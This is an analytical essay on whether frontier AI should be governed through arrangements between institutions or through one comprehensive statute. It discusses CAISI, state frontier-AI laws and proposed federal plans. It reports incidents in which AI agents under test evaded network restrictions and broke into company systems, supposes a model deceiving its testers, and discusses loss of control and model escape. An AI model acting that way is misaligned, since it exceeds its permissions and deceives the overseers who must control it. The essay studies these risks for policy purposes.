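# Whether to govern frontier AI through interfaces between institutions or through one comprehensive statute

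## The institutions that oversee frontier AI and the two designs in dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. These models write software, answer expert questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on their own. The same abilities could help an attacker shut down a power grid or make a pathogen. Another danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and those responsible cannot readily stop it. Developers, outside evaluators, regulators, security and emergency services, and international bodies monitor these dangers.

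Some people who study AI governance think safety depends mostly on the arrangements between these institutions for giving access to models, reporting accidents, and agreeing in advance what to do in an emergency. Others think these arrangements will fail when they are most needed unless one comprehensive law requires them and gives someone the power to act.

### Five institutional layers

An institutional layer is a group of bodies with the same role in oversight. Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, instead define layers by technology, from chips and data centers up to consumer applications. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, define them by instrument, from laws and standards down to certification. Sorting by institution is more useful here because the dispute is about who sees a danger and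 who may act on it.

Developers see more of their own models than any other institution does. Anthropic, for instance, trains its models, holds their weights (the numbers that determine what a model does), runs the first tests, and watches its staff use a model before anyone outside has access. It can add safeguards or withhold a model without asking permission. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and industry rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems by itself. But Anthropic cannot repair other companies' operating systems, and it has no authority over a rival that is about to release a model with the same ability.

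A developer usually sets out how it will respond to such a discovery in its safety framework, a written policy that also covers which dangerous capabilities it tests for. Companies adopted these policies before any American law required them. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which have twenty signatories by CSIS's count, already contained the idea of such a framework.

Evaluators are public or private bodies outside the developer that test a model or audit the developer's safety practices. The American government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the department recast as CAISI in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. By November 2026 the government had renamed it again,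 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing still calls it CAISI.

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, which give it no power to hold back a model, however bad the results. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue on updated terms, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

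CAISI also has little money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The UK institute does similar testing and also depends on developers' cooperation. According to the same report, CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its assessments. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the reporter that CAISI's staff had recently begun to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will mute unwelcome findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and funding.

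Regulators hold legal power over developers but see mainly what the law obliges developers to show them. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its provider and restrict its sale in the EU, but its power over a provider depends on that provider wanting to sell there.

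Security and emergency services deal with the damage. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) learns of attacks on networks and of flaws in widely used software. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and it advises hospitals, banks and utilities but mostly cannot give them orders. CISA doesn't know what happens inside a developer's laboratory unless someone tells it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, brings CISA a little closer to developers by directing it to help defenders such as rural hospitals get access to powerful models, and to help form a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software flaws.

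International bodies have the broadest view of frontier AI but the least power over it. The international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched in 2024, lets national evaluators compare their methods and could pass warnings between governments, but it cannot order a developer or a government to do anything. Sabbah and Uziel doubt that the United Nations could fill this gap, since it decides slowly and large-scale UN action might give undue weight to non-democratic states. They also point out that the biggest companies now operate at every level of the technology, from energy supply to applications, so no single organization, domestic or international, can cover everything they do.

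### Interfaces, statutes and the laws that exist

An interface is a standing arrangement through which one institution gives another access or information, or asks it to act, with the form, timing and recipient fixed beforehand. CAISI's testing agreements are an example. The term excludes phone calls between officials who happen to know each other, because nobody can rely on those calls happening again.

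A comprehensive statute is a single law that sets the duties of frontier developers, names the regulator and gives it enforcement powers. The EU's AI Act is the closest existing example. Three American states have passed narrower laws, starting with California's SB 53, which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) called the nation's first frontier AI safety legislation. The AI Act's rules and SB 53 already apply, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027.

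| Law | Takes effect | Who it covers | Main duties | Who oversees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties where a model poses "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 training operations) | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for systemic-risk models also testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | European Commission, through the AI Office |
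| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | January 1, 2027 | As in California | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, ownership disclosure | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
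| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus summaries of internal-use risk and a yearly independent audit | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |

The state laws share a template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will run the same models in those states as elsewhere. All three laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human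 supervision, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The European rules also cover societal harms such as large-scale manipulation, and CSIS concludes that they apply to more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

California and Illinois send reports to emergency management agencies, which are used to handling floods and fires. New York chose a financial regulator instead, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act gives the regulator broad authority to write rules as well as enforce them. New York's act therefore comes closest to the full definition of a comprehensive statute, though it covers only one state.

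The state laws mainly require developers to disclose information and follow policies they write themselves. None requires developers to obtain a license before releasing a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills of California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. New York and Illinois can impose civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million.

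As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier AI. The nearest federal instrument is the June executive order, under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the same official helps set the standard and judges who meets it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The public cannot easily check either, because the voluntary framework, which the administration finished in August,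 was still unreleased in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### One dangerous finding under each design

Suppose CAISI tests an unreleased model and finds that it can break into water utilities' control systems without human help. The developer's engineers already use the model every day. Who learns of the finding, and who may act on it?

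Under present American arrangements the developer learns of it, and so may any specialists from other agencies who joined the test. The developer can delay the release, and its safety framework may commit it to doing so. California might hear nothing for weeks. SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, requires prompt reports of a "critical safety incident", and the definition covers four things:

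- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A bad test result on its own is none of these. Lending a model to an evaluator does not count as deploying it, so the developer does not yet have to publish a transparency report. A large developer normally sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and the finding might appear there if the developer judges that it bears on internal use. Even then, SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the release.

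The federal government has some power to restrict frontier models without an AI statute. In June 2026, according to CSIS, it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a danger that comes from the developer's own use of a model inside the country.

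If the institutions had built interfaces first, the testing agreement would already specify who must receive such a finding and how quickly. The recipients might be the developer's head of safety and a duty officer at CISA. CISA could start warning utilities and the makers of their control software that day. The developer would also have made an if-then commitment, a promise to take a named action if a model crosses a named threshold. Here, the action might be to hold the release until the utilities had fixed the flaws. Each body would act with the powers it already has, and the developer would still make the decision about the model. If it broke its promise, the others could do little more than say so publicly or end the agreement.

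Under a comprehensive statute, the developer would have to report the finding to a regulator. The regulator could demand the model and the test records, order a delay, limit internal use, and fine a developer that refused. One named official would have the power to act. How soon CISA learned of the finding would depend on whether the statute required the regulator to pass it on. A regulator without its own testers would still have to ask the evaluator what the result meant. The regulator's power over unreleased models would also depend on the law's wording. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is debatable how much the AI Office could do about a model still in the laboratory.

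### What the dispute is about

The two designs can overlap. A statute can create interfaces, as SB 53 did when it set up the channel for quarterly risk summaries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring that the independent auditor receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. However, the developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law's framework and disclosure rules, rather than testing what a model can do. Interfaces can also exist without a statute, as CAISI's record of evaluations shows.

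A statute can also leave a connection between institutions optional. SB 53 allows California's emergency office to forward incident reports to the federal government but does not require it to. The state laws also let a developer satisfy some of their requirements by meeting an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. A later federal law could therefore take over part of the states' work without anyone having to start again.

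Few people, then, would want only one of the two designs. They disagree about which to build first, because legislators and the small number of officials who understand these models have limited time, and about which to rely on most in a crisis. People who expect the typical emergency to go wrong through slowness or confusion, with the warning in one office and the means to respond in another, will put interfaces first. Those who expect a developer under commercial pressure to refuse a request, or a government to neglect a voluntary program, will want the statute first.

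## The case for building on interfaces between institutions

The case for interfaces begins with an unplanned division of labor among institutions. A developer can read its model's logs, a cloud company can cut off the computers the model runs on, a water utility can switch its pumps to manual control, and a government can order people to act. None can do the others' work, and in a serious emergency all of them may have to respond within hours.

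Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that even extremely effective prevention will sometimes fail. If safeguards stop 99 percent of serious attempts at misuse, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is still about 63 percent. Once one does, the harm depends largely on how quickly several institutions can work out what is happening and respond together. Developers and governments have put most of their effort into prevention so far, so Mengesha concludes that additional effort would now do more good in the connections between institutions, but accepts that prevention still matters most where humanity's survival is at stake.

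Mengesha comes closest to stating the whole thesis, but other writers have argued parts of it. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that response mechanisms must exist before a crisis, and points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating a response to AI incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, requires information about many companies' systems, which no single company or agency can collect. It finds the EU's AI Act too narrow for this because the Act assigns duties to each company according to its role. The paper favors connections through a hub, and proposes pooling the information in the AI Office or another central body.

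An incident in 2026 shows why supporters worry about speed. Between May and July, AI agents under test at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outsiders with access to the same logs might have recognized the pattern sooner. But an interface cannot pass on a warning that nobody has recognized. A broad statute might not have helped either. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty because pre-market testing is exempt.

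### Why coordination gets too little investment

Mengesha examined the safety frameworks of leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each framework names who decides and commits the developer to stricter safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. But the thresholds govern only what one company does with its own models, and the frameworks treat each type of danger separately. They offer little guidance if, for example, a cyberattack disables the safety systems of biology laboratories. They also don't cover a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to make itself more capable, which might or might not be an emergency. Mengesha warns that in such a case, the people in charge would be having the crucial conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others make decisions.

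In Mengesha's account, this gap persists because coordination is a public good that a few must pay for and many benefit from. If a developer staffs an emergency desk around the clock and runs drills with power companies, it bears the cost while the power companies and their customers get most of the benefit. A precise plan also leaves the developer less room to bargain with regulators and rivals than a vague one, because everyone can see when the developer has broken its word. Precise thresholds are also hard to set. One that is too sensitive causes false alarms until people stop listening, and one that is too lax lets harm build up unnoticed.

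If Mengesha is right, information sharing in emergencies should lag behind other kinds of oversight, and it does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. More than 40 percent had relatively stable arrangements for developer disclosure, and more than 40 percent had them for independent verification. Only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because governments may have started with the easier tasks.

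Other dangerous fields have found ways to pay for coordination, and Mengesha draws on three of them:

- **Critical infrastructure.** In the United States, a designated federal agency leads each sector, such as energy or water, and brings its owners and operators together through permanent channels.
- **Disease outbreaks.** The International Health Regulations oblige countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time.
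- **Nuclear accidents.** The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for classifying accidents, so officials do not have to argue in the middle of a crisis about what a "serious" one means.

All three fields rely on advance commitments to notify others, compatible procedures, and a permanent forum. Governments back each arrangement, however, and the health regulations are mandatory, so the examples are good evidence for interfaces but weak evidence that they can work without law.

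Mengesha also sees reasons why AI will be harder. Its harms do not fit neat categories, a crisis may leave less time to respond, and the older fields built trust over decades of practice. Mengesha considers these reasons to start before the first disaster.

Past crises support starting early. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, compared the 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and WannaCry, a 2017 cyberattack that locked up more than 200,000 computers in a day. It concluded that crisis responses work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. In 2008 central banks and finance ministries had all of these. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization was already weak and could not enforce its advice, so countries improvised. Yet Chatham House also credits the speed of the 2008 response to emergency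 powers that let a few officials bypass the usual vetoes, so that success owed as much to concentrated authority as to good connections between institutions.

A small study of imagined AI crises had similarly mixed results. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines which government capabilities would help in 28 scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control and seizures of power. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. Coordination nearly always helped but rarely changed the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions could do so in just 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model already in use, the highest share of any capability rated. These numbers are only illustrative, because the researchers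 did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice.

### The Morris worm and the network that followed

Supporters of interfaces often point to the internet, which grew to cover the world without a central government. In September 2026, leaders of more than 30 mostly European countries called for stronger controls on frontier AI and suggested exploring a new international institution to set standards and bring states together when models cross thresholds. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, endorses their demands for mandatory testing, independent evaluation and incident reporting, but is wary of the proposed institution. He points out that on the internet, one organization develops technical standards, regional registries hand out network addresses, and another body coordinates domain names,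 but none of them runs the whole system.

His main example is the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and began to spread across the internet on November 2, 1988. The internet was then a research network of about 60,000 computers. The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of them within hours, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. University experts removed it from most sites in two days, but they had trouble warning one another and distributing repairs. FIRST, an association of response teams that grew out of these events, recalls that people duplicated each other's work and proposed conflicting solutions.

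Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA responded by creating the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, a permanent team to handle incidents, coordinate repairs and issue public alerts (Houle 2007, in *FIRST*). The Energy Department opened its own team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in February 1989. CERT's founders had expected other teams to follow. The computer scientist William Scherlis told *Communications of the ACM* that they also wanted a place where institutions could safely share information they might not want to make public.

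The growing number of incident response teams had different funders, reporting rules, languages and time zones, and they communicated badly when another worm struck in October 1989. In 1990 they formed FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, to exchange information and coordinate across borders. By 2007 it had 188 members in 41 countries. Komaitis uses this history to argue for building expertise close to where problems occur and then connecting it.

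Komaitis grants that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, which makes the lesson harder to apply to AI. The people who fought the Morris worm had the infected machines in front of them, so they could take the program apart and unplug a computer without asking anyone. But a few companies hold the weights of the leading AI models, and outsiders usually cannot inspect or repair those models.

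The analogy therefore suits some emergencies better than others. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their software suppliers control the systems that need repair, and a network like FIRST could help them quickly. If a model escapes control inside its developer's laboratory, the developer and its cloud provider hold nearly all the means of stopping it, and everyone else depends on what they choose to share.

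Komaitis argues that concentration makes independent expertise more urgent, because governments otherwise rely on evidence from the companies they are trying to regulate. He wants a network of evaluators with common methods, secure ways to share sensitive findings, and controlled access to models. But even Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand that access, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

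The history of internet security also shows that a network of experts can tell people what to fix but cannot make them fix it. After the Morris worm, intruders entered several computer systems through a known software flaw. In one case, GAO found, the supplier had not provided a fix, and in another, the supplier had provided one but nobody had installed it. Almost thirty years later, WannaCry also spread through a known flaw, even though response teams existed all over the world by then.

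The early network had more central direction than the analogy suggests, and the people closest to the event saw a need for both decentralized management and central coordination. A federal agency founded the first response center. A DARPA official told GAO that decentralized management had given the internet the flexibility to grow, but the auditors concluded that the lack of a central point for security had hampered the response. They recommended that a group of federal agencies provide policy, direction and coordination for the whole internet.

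### Polycentric governance

Political scientists call the kind of system Komaitis admires polycentric governance. In such a system, several partly independent centers make decisions about the same problem, each within its own area, while monitoring one another. The idea is most closely associated with Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her work on how communities manage common resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) traces the idea to earlier research on "polycentric political systems" and describes Ostrom's version as an alternative to choosing between central government and the market.

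Supporters of this approach make two main claims. The first is that several centers adapt faster than one, because they can try different rules and copy what works. American states have already done this with frontier AI, as when Illinois added an audit to California's template. The second is that several centers are harder to capture, because a company that wins over one regulator still has to deal with the others, and with investors, customers and the press.

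Having several centers also protects against a center that fails to share information. The Bennett School (2024), at the University of Cambridge, found that during the pandemic Britain's central government kept essential data within its own departments. Local officials managing the crisis went so long without guidance that some had to do their own modeling. They could at least act on their own judgment, though a legal duty to share the data would have helped them more.

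These advantages depend on the centers being independent in practice. Suppose a regulator, an evaluator and a foreign government all rely on the same summary from a developer. If the summary leaves something out, all three will miss it, so their three checks amount to little more than one. Frontier AI is especially prone to this problem because so much of the evidence comes from inside a few companies.

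Rosenbacke and colleagues apply polycentric governance to frontier AI in unusual detail. They observe that the ability to build a model, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it lie in different hands, with no structure connecting them. Their remedy starts with three questions that every organization involved should answer in public:

- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
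- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each institution can then use the power it already has, without waiting for a treaty. A developer can publish who has the authority to stop a training run. A legislature can attach the questions to defense budgets, a pension fund can vote its shares against a company that refuses to answer them, and a hospital can refuse to buy from that company. Proponents hope this will start a race to the top, in which companies that can show who checked their models win more customers.

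The case is weakest where it relies on buyers and investors to use their power. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that investors in frontier AI are betting on speed, and that without pressure from customers and owners, the first company to open up ends up worse off for it. An investor who expects to profit from a fast release has little reason to ask who could have delayed it.

### When each overseer waits for another

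A familiar weakness of polycentric systems is that when several institutions see a problem, each may assume that another is dealing with it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. In the case of the model that can break into water utilities, CAISI's testers may assume that the developer will warn CISA, while the developer may assume that the government specialists who joined the test have already done so. Both would be acting reasonably, but the utilities would get no warning.

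During WannaCry, some British hospital organizations similarly shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough. *Towards a Sane Compromise on AI Part 3* (From the New World) argues more generally that overlapping powers over AI produce legal confusion and difficult handoffs between agencies, and calls for a single point of intervention.

Supporters of interfaces reply that the remedy is to name a leader in advance. Mengesha and colleagues recommend assigning a lead institution to each type of crisis, which costs little. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes specialist working groups with ready-made plans for isolating networks, cutting off access to a model and passing extreme cases to the National Security Council. Each group would know before an incident which responses it was responsible for.

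This reply largely succeeds within one government. A well-designed interface names who receives a warning and sets a deadline for answering it, so a missing answer is also a signal. A president can also decide by executive order which agency leads. Britain moved in this direction after WannaCry by centralizing its response to cyber emergencies. Disputes between the lead agency and a developer are harder to settle, because naming a lead agency does not oblige a private company to follow it.

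### When a company gains by staying silent

Mengesha suggests that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. Recent events offer some support. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into another company prompted its rival Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. But OpenAI would have struggled to keep the break-in quiet, since the victim was another company.

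The suggestion is much weaker when nobody outside the company knows about the problem. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model has been deceiving its testers. Telling others could delay the release, attract lawsuits and help competitors. By Mengesha's own explanation of why coordination gets too little investment, the company would say as little as possible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes growing concern that developers under competitive pressure are already behaving this way, by quietly raising their risk thresholds and releasing models without published safety evaluations. Sawaf (2026) objects that every major approach to AI governance now in use depends on the cooperation of the company it is supposed to govern.

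One reply is to make disclosure safer. The CERT Coordination Center offered confidentiality, and a similar arrangement could persuade an AI developer to share an embarrassing near miss, though it would work less well if the developer feared that the recipient would try to stop a release. Another reply is to reward disclosure. Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses, in which companies that file good plans gain advantages such as eligibility for government contracts, and those that fail to carry out their plans face financial penalties. These incentives might well work, but they require a public body with money and legal authority, which brings the proposal much closer to a statute.

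Mengesha's best reply is that starting imperfect coordination now is better than starting perfect coordination later, because institutions need practice. Even the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding, require more than many countries have been able to carry out. Voluntary interfaces only have to improve on waiting for this argument to hold, even if they are not sufficient. They very probably do in emergencies where everyone wants the same outcome, such as an attack by outsiders.

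A voluntary arrangement risks making a law seem unnecessary. Mengesha warns that filed plans could create false confidence, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect markets to treat published answers as a sign that someone is managing the problem. Partly for this reason, several supporters of interfaces want law to follow. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* presents its warning system as a voluntary pilot that should later become statutory. Rosenbacke and colleagues would move from publication to contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, and then to legislation. They write that a developer that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw from its contract or move the work abroad, and that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will therefore need licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

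## The case for one comprehensive statute

Supporters of a comprehensive statute would begin with the legal powers that Rosenbacke and colleagues leave until last. These supporters agree that developers, evaluators and emergency services need to share information, but they don't expect a company to keep sharing it once doing so becomes expensive. They therefore think a legislature should first decide what developers owe the public and who can enforce those duties.

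By late 2026 this view had supporters inside the industry. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, had published a more detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August.

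### What a law could add

A developer can leave a voluntary arrangement as soon as staying is against its interests. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* contends that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years. A revised commitment can be an improvement, but at present the developer alone decides whether it is. Joint promises are no easier to enforce. The leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new laws and no real enforcement by early December.

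Amodei thinks companies can push one another to adopt better practices voluntarily, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But this pressure works only on companies that care about the same recruits, customers or press coverage. As Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Amodei warns that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public, and concludes that only a legal mandate can ensure that everyone complies.

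A law would also put competitors on equal terms. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rivals could use those weeks to catch up, so a company that is careful alone loses ground. If the law required the same care from everyone, they would all face the delay. But this holds only for companies the law can reach, and a Chinese developer could carry on as before. Amodei would therefore combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of data centers, and better protection of model weights. The equal-terms argument depends on these measures, most of which lie outside a safety statute.

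Supporters also want a named regulator that answers to elected officials. If the regulator ignored a warning, a congressional committee could summon its head to explain. At present it is hard to know whom to summon or what rule to hold them to. According to ARI, the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. But ARI's own proposal leaves open whether one authority, such as the Department of Commerce, or several agencies would run the scheme. Splitting the work could again make it unclear who is responsible.

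A regulator needs money and staff. CAISI's $10 million a year would not be enough to examine every leading developer continuously. ARI calls for dedicated funding and hiring authority, perhaps using the special pay rules of a national laboratory to attract people who can test these models. A statute would make such funding easier to defend but could not guarantee it, because Congress normally has to approve an agency's spending every year.

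The biggest difference between a statute and an interface is that a statute can create the legal power to stop a release or a training run. The American government already stops some releases without a statute written for the purpose. It restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 and also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Supporters argue that a statute would limit this power as well as strengthen it, since developers would know the criteria in advance and could challenge an order in court. This is one of their better arguments, and it should appeal even to people who distrust regulators, because the alternative in practice is a government that blocks models without published rules.

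### ARI's blueprint

ARI's plan covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and that spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that addresses five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- hacking;
- AI that automates AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence operations;
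- autonomy, including loss of control.

The three state laws already require published frameworks but do not require them to be adequate. ARI's proposed remedy combines standards, assurance and transparency, which it considers inseparable.

Federal standards would set the minimum that a framework must contain. Without them, a developer could set its danger thresholds so high that no model reached them, follow its own policy exactly, and pass every audit. ARI would let developers contribute their expertise, but the regulator would write the standards and could require more than the industry's usual practice.

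Without assurance, the public would have only a developer's word that it meets the federal standards. ARI distinguishes two kinds. Compliance assurance checks whether the developer follows its framework, and adequacy assurance checks whether the framework meets the standards. Government teams would test the models, and a permanent oversight team, modeled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine safety practices. ARI wants both testing and examination because a test can reveal that a model crossed a threshold and the developer did nothing, while an examination can reveal that the developer never ran the test.

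Private evaluators could eventually take over much of the compliance work. ARI sees no healthy market for them yet, so the government would do all examinations at first. Later, an accredited private evaluator would examine each type of danger alongside the government. In the last phase, two private evaluators would do so, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. Federal examiners would keep a share of the work to maintain their skills, and they would always judge adequacy themselves.

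Transparency in this plan means only that developers would report confidentially to the government on how far AI has taken over their own research. They would file every three months, and within four business days of any major change, much as public companies report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous research and the share of its results that a person examines. Without them, the regulator could spend months writing standards for models that a developer had already surpassed in private.

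ARI overstates the case when it calls the three parts inseparable. Confidential reports on automated research would give the government useful information even if it had no standards to enforce. The claim is much more convincing for standards and assurance, because if either is missing, the developer gets to choose what it complies with or judge its own compliance.

ARI would give a few senior officials emergency powers to address dangers that the standards fail to anticipate. These officials could halt a model's development, internal use or release, or recall it. An order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court considered the request. The court could uphold the order only if there were substantial evidence of present or imminent severe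 harm.

In the earlier example of an unreleased model that can break into water utilities, ARI's plan would require the developer's framework to state when to stop development or use, so the developer might have to act before any official did. If it refused, an official could order its engineers to stop using the model that day. The government might then struggle in court, because a model's ability to attack a utility does not show that an attack is imminent. The plan also would not ensure that anyone warned the utilities, because its reports go to the federal government, where someone would still have to pass the warning to CISA.

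### Amodei's outline

Amodei's outline is less detailed than ARI's plan but more ambitious in one respect, because it would regulate how fast AI improves. Stanton describes its five principles:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security dangers.
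3. Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities without human involvement.
5. Legislation would moderate the pace at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The government could block a model's training, internal use or commercial release if the model posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret. Like ARI, he would regulate models before anyone outside the company can use them. This matters because a developer's own engineers may be the first to use a dangerous model.

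The speed limit might be a waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen give as 60 to 90 days. A developer that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones could study it during the wait but could not use it to help build the next one. Testers would have a chance to find hidden faults before the model influenced its successor. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for everyone. The gap supports the equal-terms argument, since a company may accept a much longer delay if its rivals must accept it too.

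The fifth principle would be the hardest to put into law. A court can check the length of a waiting period, but researchers have no agreed unit for an industry's overall progress. A legislature would have to choose a measure, and developers would have an incentive to do well on it without slowing down much. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

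### Microsoft's framework and the Finnish-Norwegian call

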